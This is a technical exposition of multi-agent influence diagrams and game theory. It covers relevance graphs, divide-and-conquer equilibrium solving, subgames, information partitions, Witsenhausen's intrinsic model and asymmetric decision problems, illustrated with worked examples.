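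In Koller and Milch's card game, Ana looks at a card and decides whether to bet. Ben sees her bet but not the card, then decides whether to bet himself. Both payoffs depend on the card and the two bets. Unlike in the game with open hands, Ben needs to know Ana's rule even though he observes her decision, because what he can infer about the card from her bet depends on which cards she bets on. In the diagram, Ana's bet is a collider because it has two parents, the card and the added node R. Observing the bet opens the path from R through the bet to the card and on to Ben's payoff. The company in the hiring game also needs to know the workers' policy, since a degree proved hard work under one policy and was no more informative than a coin toss under another.

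The test is sound, meaning that if B is not s-reachable from A, then A does not rely on B, whatever numbers the tables contain. It is complete in the weaker sense that if B is s-reachable from A, then A relies on B in some game with the same graph, though perhaps not in the game at hand. Suppose that in a simultaneous game each player's payoff is one amount for their own move plus another for the opponent's. The graph has all the arcs of the closed-hands game, so each decision is s-reachable from the other, yet each player has the same best move whatever the other does. No test that uses only the graph could do better, because the two games have the same graph.

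For each decision, Bayes-Ball finds everything s-reachable from it in time proportional to the size of the diagram, so testing all the decisions takes at most quadratic time. Hammond and colleagues apply the same test to chance and utility nodes to find out which probability tables or payoffs a player needs to know, and call the wider version r-reachability. Some later papers, such as *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023), keep the added parents in the drawing permanently and call the result a mechanised diagram.

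### Solving a game in pieces

The relevance graph has a node for each decision and an arrow from A to B if A relies on B. (Authors differ on the direction, and in mechanised diagrams the arrow runs from B to A.) In the Tree Killer game, PoisonTree has arrows to TreeDoctor and BuildPatio. BuildPatio has an arrow to TreeDoctor because Alice needs Bob's rule to interpret a doctor's visit. TreeDoctor has no outgoing arrows, so we can settle Bob's rule first, then Alice's rule for BuildPatio, and then her rule for PoisonTree.

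If the relevance graph has a cycle, no such order exists for the decisions in it, so Koller and Milch group decisions into strongly connected components. A strongly connected component is a set of nodes in which a path of arrows leads from each node to every other, and to which no node can be added without breaking this property. A decision outside every cycle is a component by itself. Components can't rely on each other in a cycle, because they would then form a single component, so there is always an order in which to solve them. The algorithm runs as follows.

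1. Give every decision an arbitrary rule that assigns positive probability to every option.
2. Pick a component that relies only on components already solved.
3. Hold all rules outside the component fixed, which turns those decisions into chance nodes. Convert the smaller diagram that remains into a game tree and find a Nash equilibrium with a standard solver.
4. Replace the component's arbitrary rules with the equilibrium ones, and go back to step 2 until no component is left.

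The rules in step 1 must randomise for the same reason the definition needed its extra clause. If Alice never poisoned the tree under her initial rule, her patio rule for the case where she did could be anything.

The algorithm solves the Tree Killer game in three steps, each comparing only a few numbers. It starts with Bob, who does best to call the doctor only if the tree is sick. If the doctor has come, then, the tree must be sick and will die with probability 0.4, so building the patio is worth 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 10 = 14 to Alice. If the doctor hasn't come, the tree is healthy and building loses 10, so Alice builds only after a visit. Finally, poisoning the tree is worth 0.8 × 14 − 5 = 6.2 and not poisoning it is worth 0.1 × 14 = 1.4, so in the equilibrium Alice poisons the tree.

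Applied to one decision at a time, this procedure is backward induction, which game theorists have long used for games where everyone sees every move. The Tree Killer game has hidden moves, and no smaller part of its game tree can be solved on its own, because every branch after the root splits Bob's information sets.

The separate solutions form an equilibrium of the whole game because each component's rules stay optimal as the algorithm solves the rest. When the algorithm solves a component, its rules are best responses to the rules in force at that moment. The algorithm later replaces many of those other rules, but only ones that the component does not rely on. By definition, replacing one of these leaves every rule in the component optimal, so replacing many, one at a time, does too.

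This shows that a player can't gain by changing one rule, but they might still gain by changing several together. Perfect recall rules that out. Players who remember an earlier choice of their own, and everything they knew when making it, don't need to know the rule that produced it, so their later decisions never rely on their earlier ones. If a player changes several rules at once, the last of those decisions doesn't rely on the others, so its original rule is still optimal and the player loses nothing by restoring it. The same then holds for the decision before it, and so on back to the original policy, which is therefore at least as good as the changed one. The same argument, applied to components instead of single decisions, covers a player who changes rules in several components. It only requires that each player's own decisions not rely on one another in a circle, a weaker condition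 known as sufficient recall.

### The road, with 34 builders

Koller and Milch tried the algorithm on their road game. Each owner relies on the owner across the road and the one immediately to the south, neither of whom has built yet. Owners do not rely on the plots to the north, because they can see what was built there, and the private information behind those buildings doesn't affect their own payoffs, whereas the hidden card does affect Ben's. The components are therefore pairs of facing plots, and the algorithm solves them from south to north.

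With 34 plots, the full game tree has 3⁶⁸ leaves, about 2.8 × 10³². The algorithm instead solves small trees for each of the 17 pairs, using the game-solving program Gambit. Each small tree has to branch on only six three-valued variables (the pair's decisions, their private information and the two buildings just to the north), so it has at most 729 leaves. Solving the whole game took about 1 hour 21 minutes, a little under five minutes per pair, and the running time grew polynomially with the number of plots.

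Koller and Milch's comparison for small games is less fair. They argue that standard methods already fail with four plots because many of them use the strategic form, a table with one entry for every combination of pure strategies. An owner in the second row has 27 information sets and so 3²⁷ pure strategies, and an owner in the first row has 3³. For four plots, their formula gives 3⁶⁰ entries, about 4.2 × 10²⁸. The 2001 paper prints 4.7 × 10²⁷ (3⁵⁸), which is too low by a factor of nine.

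Both numbers measure the strategic form, which is a wasteful way to write the game down. The tree for four plots has only 6,561 leaves, and a solver can use the sequence form instead, which records the probability of each sequence of a player's own moves rather than of each complete plan. The four owners together need 9 + 9 + 81 + 81 = 180 probabilities. Koller and Milch themselves cite methods from 1962 and 1994 that work directly on the tree. Those were designed for two players, but Govindan and Wilson soon developed one that handles more.

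The decomposition still has a real advantage at 34 plots, because no program can store a tree that large. The advantage probably begins at around eight plots, where the tree has 43 million leaves, and not at four.

The result also depends on how little the owners see. *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) considers the version where every owner sees all the plots to the north, which makes the decision rules unmanageably large. An owner can't just ignore the distant plots, because the neighbour across the road sees them too and may act on them. But if both ignore them, neither gains by starting to look. The paper's algorithm therefore deletes all the information arcs and restores only those that some player would then have a reason to use. Here it restores only the arcs from the adjacent row, so each owner has at most 27 contexts and the road again splits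 into pairs. Every equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original, but some of the original equilibria are lost, and in certain games these include the one that all the players would prefer.

### Subgames, and threats nobody would carry out

A subgame of a game tree is a subtree that contains everything after its first point and does not split any information set. Reinhard Selten used subgames in the 1960s to address the weakness of Nash equilibrium at points that play never reaches. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a policy profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play does not reach when the players follow the profile.

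Hammond and colleagues define subgames for diagrams too. A subgame is a set of nodes that must include every node on a directed path between two of its members. It must also include any node whose rule, probability table or payoffs a decision in the set relies on. Nodes outside the set can affect the players' situation only through their values, so each combination of values for the outside parents gives a separate small game to solve.

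Their example has two taxis from competing companies and two neighbouring hotels, one expensive and one cheap. The first taxi parks in front of one hotel, and the second sees this before it parks. Guests of the expensive hotel tip better, but two taxis at the same hotel compete for guests. The payoffs are below, with the first taxi's listed first.

| | Second taxi: expensive | Second taxi: cheap |
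|---|---|---|
| First taxi: expensive | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |
| First taxi: cheap | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

The game has three Nash equilibria in pure strategies. In one, the first taxi takes the expensive hotel and the second plans to go to whichever hotel the first doesn't choose. In another, the second taxi plans to take the expensive hotel no matter what, so the first takes the cheap one and gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get by joining the second. In the third, the second taxi plans always to take the cheap hotel, and the first takes the expensive one.

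The second taxi's decision does not rely on the first's, so that decision and the second taxi's payoff form a subgame for each place where the first taxi might park. If the first taxi is at the expensive hotel, the second earns 3 at the cheap hotel and 2 at the expensive one, so its plan to take the expensive hotel regardless is a threat it would not carry out. Its plan to always take the cheap hotel fails when the first taxi is at the cheap hotel, because it then earns 1 instead of 5. Only the first equilibrium is subgame perfect.

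In this game the tree has the same two subgames as the diagram, as it does whenever players move in turn and see everything. That changes if the first taxi's fuel tank is either low or full, only the first taxi knows which, and a low tank lowers its payoff by 1 wherever it parks. The tree now starts with a chance event for the fuel, and the second taxi's information sets join points from both branches because it cannot see the fuel level. Any smaller subtree would cut through those sets, so the only subgame left is the whole game, and all three equilibria are subgame perfect in the tree, including the one that relies on the threat. In the diagram, the new fuel node has no arc into the second taxi's decision or payoff, so the second taxi's subgame remains and still rules out the threat.

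Hammond and colleagues give a similar example, in which the diagram has four proper subgames and the tree has none. Some of the four can leave out later moves because the earlier player can choose well without knowing the later player's rule. A subgame of a tree can never leave out later moves. Hammond and colleagues also prove that every subgame perfect equilibrium of a diagram is subgame perfect in the corresponding tree, but the converse can fail. The diagram's stricter standard seems right in the taxi game, since a fuel gauge that the second driver neither sees nor cares about shouldn't make an empty threat acceptable. Requiring a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which selects the same profiles in both representations, would also rule out the threat in the tree, but subgame perfection is a simpler idea.

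### When the whole game is one component

None of this helps if every decision relies, directly or through others, on every other. In the hiring game, for example, the worker needs to know whom the company hires, and the company needs to know who goes to university. The game's relevance graph is a single component, so the divide-and-conquer algorithm can't split it and has to use the tree solver on the whole game.

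Subgame perfection also adds no restriction on play inside a component. In the hiring equilibrium where nobody studies, it doesn't rule out the company's plan to reject graduates, because the only subgame is the whole game. Trembling-hand perfection doesn't rule out this equilibrium either. If hard-working and lazy people occasionally study by mistake, and equally often, then 40% of the few graduates are hard-working, and rejecting them is still the company's best choice.

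In other games, trembling-hand perfection does select an equilibrium, though not always a welcome one. Hammond and colleagues describe two governments that decide at the same time whether to launch a cyberattack on each other. If both attack, each loses 2. If only one attacks, the victim loses 4 and the attacker gains nothing. The game has a Nash equilibrium in which both attack and another in which neither does. But if there is any chance that the other side attacks by mistake, attacking halves the expected loss, so trembling-hand perfection rules out the equilibrium in which neither attacks.

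Large components can still contain independences that a solver can use. In *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games*, Blum, Shelton and Koller (2011) chose test games that do not decompose. In one, landowners along a road announce plans for their plots, receive a noisy report of a neighbour's plan, and then build. The method, adapted from Govindan and Wilson's, distorts the payoffs until the game has an obvious equilibrium, then gradually removes the distortion and follows the equilibrium as it moves. Each step requires calculating how each player's payoff responds to the others' strategies. On a game tree, this means summing over the leaves. Blum and colleagues instead use standard inference algorithms for Bayesian networks, whose running time depends on how densely the diagram connects its variables.

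They solved this road game for up to nine owners. With nine, the tree has 2²⁶ leaves, about 67 million. They ran Gambit and the tree version of their own method only on smaller games, because larger ones needed too much time and memory. The method sometimes cycled and had to restart from a new distortion, on average 1.2 times per game with eight owners. It also requires every player to give each move at least a small positive probability, so it finds equilibria of a very slightly altered game.

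Blum and colleagues also proved that deciding whether a diagram has more than one Nash equilibrium is NP-hard, even if every node has only a few parents. An efficient general method for deciding this is therefore unlikely to exist, and a game with a small diagram can still be hard to solve.

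## What can an information arc say, and what can it not?

Relevance and subgames both depend on what the players know, but an information arc can only show that a player learns the exact value of one variable in every play of the game. Players often know less than this. For example, a buyer may hear only that a drilling site is not one of the best, or may see a survey only if the seller shares it.

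Describing knowledge without arcs helps show what arcs leave out. A situation is one combination of values for all the chance variables and decisions. A player's knowledge at a decision sorts the situations into cells, and the player can tell two situations apart only if they lie in different cells. The cells form a partition, and an information structure consists of one partition for each decision.

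The wildcatter's site can be dry, wet or soaking. These three states can be partitioned in five ways: one separates all the states, one groups them all together, and three set a single state apart from the other two. An arc from Oil lets the decision maker tell all the states apart, and without it the decision maker can't tell any of them apart. The arc can't represent the other three partitions. Two three-valued variables have nine combinations of values, which can be partitioned in 21,147 ways, and arcs from the two variables can produce only four of these.

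### Learning only part of a value

Suppose a consultant inspects the site and tells the wildcatter only whether it is soaking. An arc from Oil to Drill would give the wildcatter too much information, and leaving it out would give too little. We can instead add a helper node, Report, which is a chance node that represents the message. Report has Oil as its parent and two values, "soaking" and "not soaking", and its table contains only zeros and ones. An arc then runs from Report to Drill.

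If the report is "not soaking", the site is dry with probability 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and wet with probability 0.375, so drilling loses $25,000 on average and the wildcatter should not drill. Drilling only after a "soaking" report gives an expected 0.2 × $200,000 = $40,000, compared with $20,000 with no information and $55,000 with full knowledge of the oil. The report is therefore worth $20,000, but a modeller who drew the arc straight from Oil would value it at $35,000.

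*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) treats a player's information this way in general. The player receives a signal that depends on the facts through an information channel, which is a conditional distribution. A partition is the case where the signal identifies the cell. Other channels add noise, as the seismic test does.

The same construction works for any partition whose cells depend only on variables that come before the decision. A helper node has those variables as its parents, takes one value per cell, and has an arc to the decision. *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2018) makes the corresponding point for control problems in which the decision makers act in an order set in advance. Describing their knowledge by observed variables is then equivalent to describing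 it by sets of events, at least for a class of well-behaved spaces that includes all finite ones.

The helper node can have a very large table. If a mayor learns only whether a council of 20 has passed a motion, a helper node with all 20 votes as parents needs 2²⁰ rows, about a million. The modeller can avoid this, but has to notice that a chain of nodes can keep the running total, with each node taking the previous total and one more vote as parents. The chain and a final node for the result need only 441 rows.

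Helper nodes can also hide independences. Suppose Ana picks a number from 1 to 3, and Ben learns through two helper nodes whether it is 1 and whether it is 3. Ben then knows the number, as if an arc ran from Ana's decision to his. But the s-reachability test uses only the graph, which has no such arc, so by that test Ben's decision relies on Ana's decision rule. If her payoff depends on his reply, the divide-and-conquer algorithm will solve the two decisions together as one component, although it could have solved them separately.

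### Seeing something only if another player shows it

Suppose the owner of the site knows how much oil there is but cannot afford to drill, and offers the site to a buyer for $40,000. The owner can show the buyer a genuine survey or keep it back. An arc from Oil to the buyer's decision would mean that the buyer knows how much oil there is even when the owner hides the survey. The arc should instead come from a helper node, Seen, whose parents are Oil and the owner's decision, Show. Seen has the same value as Oil ("dry", "wet" or "soaking") if the owner shows the survey, and is "nothing" otherwise. The wildcatter's seismic result needed a similar extra value for the case without a test.

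The diagram also represents what the buyer can infer from "nothing". If the owner always hid the survey, the buyer would value the site at $20,000 and refuse to pay $40,000. The owner of a wet or soaking site can do better by showing the survey, since the buyer would pay $40,000 for a site worth $50,000 or $200,000. If those owners show it, "nothing" means the site is dry, so the buyer refuses.

So the buyer needs to know the owner's rule in only one of the four contexts, "nothing". The graph cannot show this, because an arc is either present or absent for the whole game. *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) defines a more flexible relation, which lists the variables that a decision maker's knowledge depends on within a chosen set of situations. The buyer's knowledge depends on Oil if the owner shows the survey, but the corresponding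 arc disappears if the owner hides it.

### When a coin decides who moves first

In the game with two taxis and two hotels, the same taxi always arrived first. Suppose instead that a coin flip decides whether red or blue arrives first, and that the later driver sees where the other has parked. A game tree represents this easily, with the coin flip at the root, red moving first on one branch, and blue moving first on the other.

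An influence diagram with one decision node per taxi cannot represent a game in which a coin flip decides which taxi sees the other's choice. There must be a directed path from Red to Blue because blue sometimes sees red's choice, and one from Blue to Red because red sometimes sees blue's. These paths form a cycle, which influence diagrams do not allow. Adding helper nodes does not break the cycle, because a node that reveals red's choice to blue only on heads still lies on a directed path from Red to Blue.

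We can remove the cycle by splitting each taxi's decision by whether it arrives first or second. The diagram then has four decision nodes, Red First, Red Second, Blue First and Blue Second, with one arc from Red First to Blue Second and another from Blue First to Red Second. On heads, only Red First and Blue Second take effect, and on tails, only Blue First and Red Second do. Each taxi has one utility node for heads and one for tails, both with the coin as a parent. By backward induction, the taxi that arrives first takes the expensive hotel and earns 5, and the other earns 3, so before the toss each expects to earn 4.

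The drawback is that half the decisions in the diagram never happen in any given play. With five taxis in random order, the diagram would have 25 decision nodes, and each play would use only five. This is one example of how uneven branching makes diagrams grow. If something later in the game depends on where red has parked, the diagram needs another node to select the choice that took effect.

Problems with a shared goal are easier in this respect. Andersland shows in *Decoupling non-sequential stochastic control problems* that, for a large class of control problems without a fixed order, a problem with N actions is no harder than the hardest fixed-order problem with N + 1 actions. If the two taxis belonged to one company and cared only about its total income, one "first move" node and one "second move" node would be enough. In a game, each decision node must belong to one player, so each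 taxi needs its own "first move" and "second move" nodes.

All three difficulties are therefore matters of convenience. Any finite game that fits into a tree with perfect recall also fits into a diagram with the same equilibria, but the modeller has to add helper nodes and choices that have no effect, use larger tables, and accept that the graph no longer shows some independences. Some specialised diagrams reduce these problems. Unconstrained influence diagrams, for example, let a single decision maker choose the order of the decisions. Diagrams fail to represent a game only when the players' knowledge does not fit any order of play, and game trees cannot represent such a game either.

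### Witsenhausen's model: information before time

In 1971 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published a model that starts from the information partitions and adds an order of play only if one exists. He wanted to describe systems whose controllers each know something different. Teneketzis's *On Information Structures and Nonsequential Stochastic Control* lists communication networks, factories and databases among the systems whose actions may be impossible to order in advance.

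Witsenhausen's intrinsic model consists of a set of agents, each of whom makes one decision; a set of possible actions for each agent; a set of states of nature; and an information field for each agent. An agent's information field is the collection of events that the agent can recognise as having happened or not. It includes the whole set of situations and is closed under complements and countable unions. In the consultant's report, for example, the events are "soaking", "dry or wet", the certain event and the impossible one. For finite sets, a field is equivalent to a partition, whose cells are the smallest non-empty events in the field. An agent's decision rule must choose the same action in every situation in a cell.

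The events concern nature and the actions of all the agents, and the definition does not refer to time. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) turns the model into a game by dividing the agents among players and giving each player preferences over the outcomes. An agent then corresponds roughly to a decision node, and a player may own several. The games are called "product form" because the set of situations is a product of the set of states and the sets of actions.

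Arcs are a special case of fields, because a set of parents determines the field generated by the parents' values. We can also go from fields to arcs by finding the smallest set of variables that an agent's field depends on and drawing an arc from each. But this loses information, because the consultant's partial report and a full report both produce an arc from Oil.

In product form, the game with the coin needs no extra decisions. The red taxi has one agent with three cells: "heads", "tails and blue at the expensive hotel" and "tails and blue at the cheap hotel". The blue taxi also has one agent, with the cells "tails", "heads and red at the expensive hotel" and "heads and red at the cheap hotel". Each taxi has 2³ = 8 rules, the same number as in the diagram with split decisions.

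A modeller can often recover the order of play from the fields. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) describes a leader-follower game in which the follower's field includes the leader's action. The paper never specifies a time order, but the leader must act first because the follower cannot know an action before it is taken.

### Solvability and causality

In a tree, the players' rules always lead to exactly one leaf, because each move takes play one step further down. Without a tree, the outcome has to satisfy a set of simultaneous equations

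u_a = λ_a(ω, u) for every agent a

where ω is the state of nature, u is the list of all the actions, and λ_a is agent a's rule. The equations may have no solution or several. Suppose two people each choose 0 or 1, and each somehow knows the other's choice. If both copy, the outcome could be (0, 0) or (1, 1). If one copies and the other does the opposite, no outcome is consistent. This is why influence diagrams forbid cycles.

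A model is solvable if its equations have exactly one solution for every state of nature and every choice of rules. Heymann and colleagues call this property playability. It implies that an agent's information cannot depend on that agent's own action.

A model is causal if, in each situation, the agents can be ordered so that nature and the actions taken so far determine who acts next and what that agent knows. The order may differ between situations. The game with the coin is causal because the coin fixes the order. Every influence diagram is also causal, with the same order in all situations. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2020) repeats Witsenhausen's result that every causal model is solvable. With finitely many agents, this is true because we can follow the order and work out one action at a time.

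### Three people and a clap

Witsenhausen also showed that a solvable model need not be causal. His example has three agents, numbered 1 to 3 in a circle, who each choose 0 or 1. Agent i observes only the product

u(i+1) · (1 − u(i+2))

which is 1 if the next agent chooses 1 and the one after that chooses 0, and is 0 otherwise. Heymann and colleagues illustrate this with three people at a round table with their eyes closed. Each person extends either the left hand to the left or the right hand to the right. If two hands meet, the third person hears a clap.

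An agent who observes one bit has four possible rules: always choose 0, always choose 1, copy the bit, or choose its opposite. Three such rules can be combined in 4³ = 64 ways, and we can check them all.

In 56 of the combinations, at least one agent ignores what they observe. Call this agent 1. If agent 1 always chooses 0, agent 3 observes u(1) · (1 − u(2)) = 0 whatever agent 2 does. This determines agent 3's action, which in turn determines agent 2's. If agent 1 always chooses 1, agent 2 observes u(3) · (1 − u(1)) = 0 whatever agent 3 does, which determines agent 2's action and then agent 3's. So each of these combinations has exactly one outcome.

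In the other eight combinations, everyone either copies or opposes. By symmetry, only the number of opposers matters.

| Agents 1, 2 and 3 | Only outcome |
|---|---|
| copy, copy, copy | 0, 0, 0 |
| oppose, copy, copy | 1, 0, 1 |
| oppose, oppose, copy | 0, 1, 0 |
| oppose, oppose, oppose | 1, 1, 1 |

We can confirm the second row by checking both actions for agent 1. If agent 1 chooses 1, agent 2 observes 0 and copies it, agent 3 observes 1 · (1 − 0) = 1 and copies it, and agent 1 observes 0 · (1 − 1) = 0 and does the opposite, which is 1, as assumed. If agent 1 chooses 0, agent 3 observes 0 and chooses 0, so agent 2 also observes 0 and chooses 0. Agent 1 then observes 0 and must choose 1, which contradicts the assumption. The other rows can be checked in the same way.

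Every choice of rules therefore has exactly one outcome, but there is no order of play. Nature has no role in this example, so any order would have to start with the same agent every time, and that agent would act knowing nothing about the others' moves. But before moving, each of the three agents needs to know whether there has been a clap, so, as Heymann and colleagues put it, "the game cannot start".

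Neither a tree nor an influence diagram can represent this information structure. A diagram could list the four rules as options, have the agents choose among them simultaneously, and calculate the outcome in a chance node. It would give the right payoffs but would no longer show that anyone hears a clap. This loss matters little for games that people are supposed to play, but it may matter more for systems of mutual influence that have settled into an equilibrium, which scientists also describe with cyclic equations.

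Heymann and colleagues test for independence in the circle by making each agent copy or oppose at random, with one hidden coin affecting one agent's rule and a second coin affecting another's. Someone who sees all three actions can work out who copied and who opposed, so learning about one coin gives no further information about the other. The coins can be dependent given only the actions of the two affected agents. In one case, the probability that the second coin shows 1 is 0.1 or 0.474, depending on the first. An existing criterion for graphs with cycles apparently fails to establish the independence given all three actions, but their own test on fields does establish it. On acyclic graphs, their test is equivalent to d-separation.

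Control theorists have also sought the exact condition under which a system without a fixed order can run. Andersland and Teneketzis, in *Information Structures, Causality, and Nonsequential Stochastic Control I*, generalise Witsenhausen's causality condition and suggest that their results give necessary and sufficient conditions for a finite game to have a game tree. They also give problems in which every policy with a fixed order is worse than the best one without. *Non-Sequential Decentralized Stochastic Control Revisited* (2022) proves that causality is equivalent to freedom from deadlock, meaning that the agents never all end up waiting for one another.

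### Kuhn's theorem when the order varies

Kuhn's proof that a player with perfect recall can replace any mixed strategy with a behavioural one covers only trees, where each path fixes the order of moves. In product form, a player has perfect recall if the player's agents can be ordered, possibly differently in different situations, so that each agent knows which of the player's other agents have already acted, what they knew and what they did.

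Suppose an inspector visits two restaurants in an order set by a coin toss and decides at each whether to be thorough or quick. The inspector tosses another coin at home to choose between being thorough at both and being quick at both. An inspector who remembers the first visit can get the same result without planning ahead, by choosing at random at the first restaurant and repeating that choice at the second. This doesn't work if the inspector forgets the first visit.

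Heymann and colleagues prove the general result for solvable games, with some technical conditions if the action sets are infinite. If a player has perfect recall and makes finitely many decisions, then for any mixed strategy there is a behavioural strategy that gives every outcome the same probability. They fix the other players' strategies and the probabilities of nature's states first, whereas in Kuhn's theorem the same behavioural strategy works whatever strategies the opponents use. Robert Aumann had already covered infinite action sets and infinitely many moves, but only when the order of moves is fixed in advance.

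They also prove a converse for finite games in which the player's own agents have a causal order and at least two actions each. If perfect recall fails in such a game, some mixed strategy has no behavioural equivalent for some strategies of the other players and some probabilities of nature's states.

### Infinitely many moments

Solvability is again an issue for theories of games that unfold continuously, such as trading or deciding when to enter a market. Rapsch's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability*, replaces the single game tree with a "stochastic decision forest". Chance selects the tree on which the game is played. Players receive updates over time about which tree it is, and their choices can depend only on the updates they have received.

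Rapsch finds that a model in which players choose actions at each moment is well-posed only if the moments are essentially well-ordered, meaning that every set of moments has a first one. Continuous time does not satisfy this. Suppose a trader starts without a certain share and follows the rule "hold the share now if and only if I held it at some earlier moment". If the trader acts once a day, the trader never holds the share. In continuous time, the trader could also hold it at every moment after noon without breaking the rule, because before any such moment there is an earlier one, also after noon, at which the trader already held it. Any other starting time works too, so the rule has infinitely many outcomes.

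In this example, the order of moves is clear and the trader always knows the past, yet the rule does not determine what happens. Rapsch therefore treats continuous-time play as a limit of well-posed games and extends the time axis so that players can react to each other within a single instant. The resulting model has its own information sets, subgames and equilibria, and applies to games in which players choose when to act.

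## Why do problems that branch unevenly fit badly?

An influence diagram has one node for each variable, with the same values and parents in every play, whereas each path through a game tree can have its own events, options and order of moves. When a coin decided which taxi arrived first, the diagram needed four decision nodes for a game of two moves. Diagrams of other uneven problems waste space in similar ways, and in a long game the waste can grow exponentially.

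### Three kinds of unevenness

Bielza and colleagues illustrate asymmetric decision problems with an electricity company that can build an advanced reactor, a conventional one or none. A conventional reactor earns $8 billion if it works (probability 0.98) and loses $4 billion if it fails. An advanced reactor earns $12 billion if it works (0.66), loses $6 billion in a limited accident (0.244) and loses $10 billion in a major one (0.096). The company can first pay $1 billion to test the components of the advanced design, with a bad, good or excellent result. After a bad result, the regulator forbids the advanced reactor. The best plan is to test, build the advanced reactor if the result is excellent, and otherwise build the conventional one. This earns $8.13 billion on average, against $7.76 billion for building a conventional reactor straight away.

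The possible values of a variable may depend on earlier events. The company normally has three building options, but only two after a bad test result. Nielsen and Jensen (2013), in *Representing and Solving Asymmetric Bayesian Decision Problems*, call this functional asymmetry. Under structural asymmetry, a variable exists only on some paths. If the company skips the test, there is no result, and if it builds no conventional reactor, none can fail.

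The order of events may also depend on what happened earlier. *Sequential Influence Diagrams* (Jensen, Nielsen and Shenoy, 2006) describes a physician who suspects diabetes and can order a blood test, a urine test, both or neither. The physician can start with either test and see its result before deciding on the other. Bielza and colleagues call a varying order "information asymmetry", which here does not mean that players know different things.

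A problem is symmetric if the number of paths through its tree equals the number of combinations of values of all its variables, and if some tree for the problem has the variables in the same order on every path. The reactor problem does not meet the first condition, because its tree has 21 paths and its variables have 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations. The taxi game with the coin meets the first condition, with eight paths and eight combinations, but not the second. Some earlier definitions used only the first condition, and Nielsen and Jensen added the second to cover cases like the taxi game.

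### Padding the problem until it is even

To draw an ordinary influence diagram of an uneven problem, the modeller has to symmetrise it by adding dummy values and impossible combinations until all the paths have the same shape. In the reactor problem, the test gets a fourth value, "no result", as the wildcatter's seismic test did. For the regulator's ban, the modeller draws an arc from the result to the payoff of the advanced reactor and enters an enormous loss for building one after a bad result. With these numbers the ban makes no difference, because a bad result means that an accident is certain and an advanced reactor would lose $7.2 billion on average. The symmetrised problem has 144 combinations for the same 21 real paths.

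Jensen and colleagues also want to distinguish improbable outcomes from meaningless ones, but padding mixes them up. The padded diagram assigns probability 0.02 to the failure of a conventional reactor that nobody built, even though that outcome is meaningless. A bad test result for an advanced reactor that would have worked is a meaningful outcome with probability zero.

Most of the extra decision contexts are impossible, but standard algorithms still calculate a best choice for each. Qi, Zhang and Poole (2013) show this in *Solving Asymmetric Decision Problems with Influence Diagrams* with the example of a man considering a used car. He can have a mechanic test the steering, the fuel and electrical systems, or the transmission, and he can add a test of the differential only after the transmission test. With dummy values, the diagram has four options and four results for the first test,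 and two options and three results for the second. The decision to buy therefore has 4 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 96 contexts, of which only 12 can occur.

Padding works worst when the order of decisions varies. For the physician's problem, the diagram needs a "first test" and a "second test", each with three options (blood, urine, none) and five results. Leaving symptoms aside, the treatment decision has 15² = 225 contexts. The physician can be in only nine states of knowledge, since each test is positive, negative or not done. With three tests, there are 21,952 contexts for 27 states of knowledge. Jensen and Nielsen (2013), in *Probabilistic Decision Graphs for Optimization under Uncertainty*, conclude that the method scales badly and produces diagrams that are hard to read.

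In games, a penalty for a forbidden option can create false equilibria. Suppose the expensive hotel has room for only one taxi. The symmetrised diagram still lets the second taxi choose it when the first is already there, but at a loss of 1,000. If the modeller leaves the first taxi's payoff in that case at 2, there is a Nash equilibrium in which the second taxi plans to take the expensive hotel whatever the first does, and the first takes the cheap one for 3. The second taxi's plan includes an impossible move, but this doesn't reduce its payoff because the first taxi never goes to the expensive hotel. In the real game, the first taxi would take the expensive hotel and earn 5. The modeller can avoid the problem by giving the forbidden option the same consequences for both taxis as a permitted one, in this case the second taxi going to the cheap hotel.

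### A game that can stop at any move

In a centipede game, two players take turns, and each can stop the game or let it continue. Suppose Ana and Ben play one with ten moves, and Ana goes first. Stopping at move t pays the player who stops t + 1 dollars and the other player t − 1. If nobody stops, Ana gets $12 and Ben $10. At move 10, Ben would get $11 by stopping and $10 by continuing, so he would stop. Ana would therefore stop at move 9. The same reasoning applies at each earlier move, so Ana stops at move 1 and takes $2. The game tree has ten decision points and eleven leaves, one for stopping at each move and one for never stopping.

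The obvious diagram has ten decision nodes, each with all earlier decisions as parents, and one utility node per player with all ten decisions as parents. The decision at move t has 2ᵗ⁻¹ contexts, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023. Only ten of these, one per move, are positions in the real game, because in the others somebody has already stopped. Each player's payoff table has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows. Ana stops at move 1 in half of them, so those 512 rows all contain the same payoff. Each extra move adds one decision point to the tree but doubles the size of the payoff tables. Crowley uses a six-move version as an example of a game for which diagrams are ineffective.

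Adding a chance node, Running, for each move after the first solves most of the problem. Its value is "yes" if the game was still running at the previous move and the player continued, and "no" otherwise. Running is the only parent of the decision at that move. Each player has a separate utility node for each move, with that move's decision and Running as parents, and its value is nonzero only if the game ends there.

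| Ten moves | Game tree | Obvious diagram | Diagram with Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision points or contexts | 10 | 1,023 | 19 |
| Payoff entries per player | 11 | 1,024 | 38 |
| Rows in helper tables | – | – | 34 |

Every count for the diagram with Running grows linearly with the number of moves, so the size of a diagram depends heavily on how the modeller draws it. *Temporal Action-Graph Games* (Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Pfeffer, 2009) similarly distinguishes the direct diagram of a game from an indirect one with many deterministic chance nodes.

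The smaller diagram lacks the no-forgetting arcs, so it does not satisfy Koller and Milch's formal definition of perfect recall. Ana's decision at move 9 has only Running as a parent, not her own choices at moves 1, 3, 5 and 7. She still loses no information that matters. If Running is "yes", everyone has continued at every move, so she knows the whole history. If it is "no", she can't tell who stopped or when, but nothing she does can change the payoffs.

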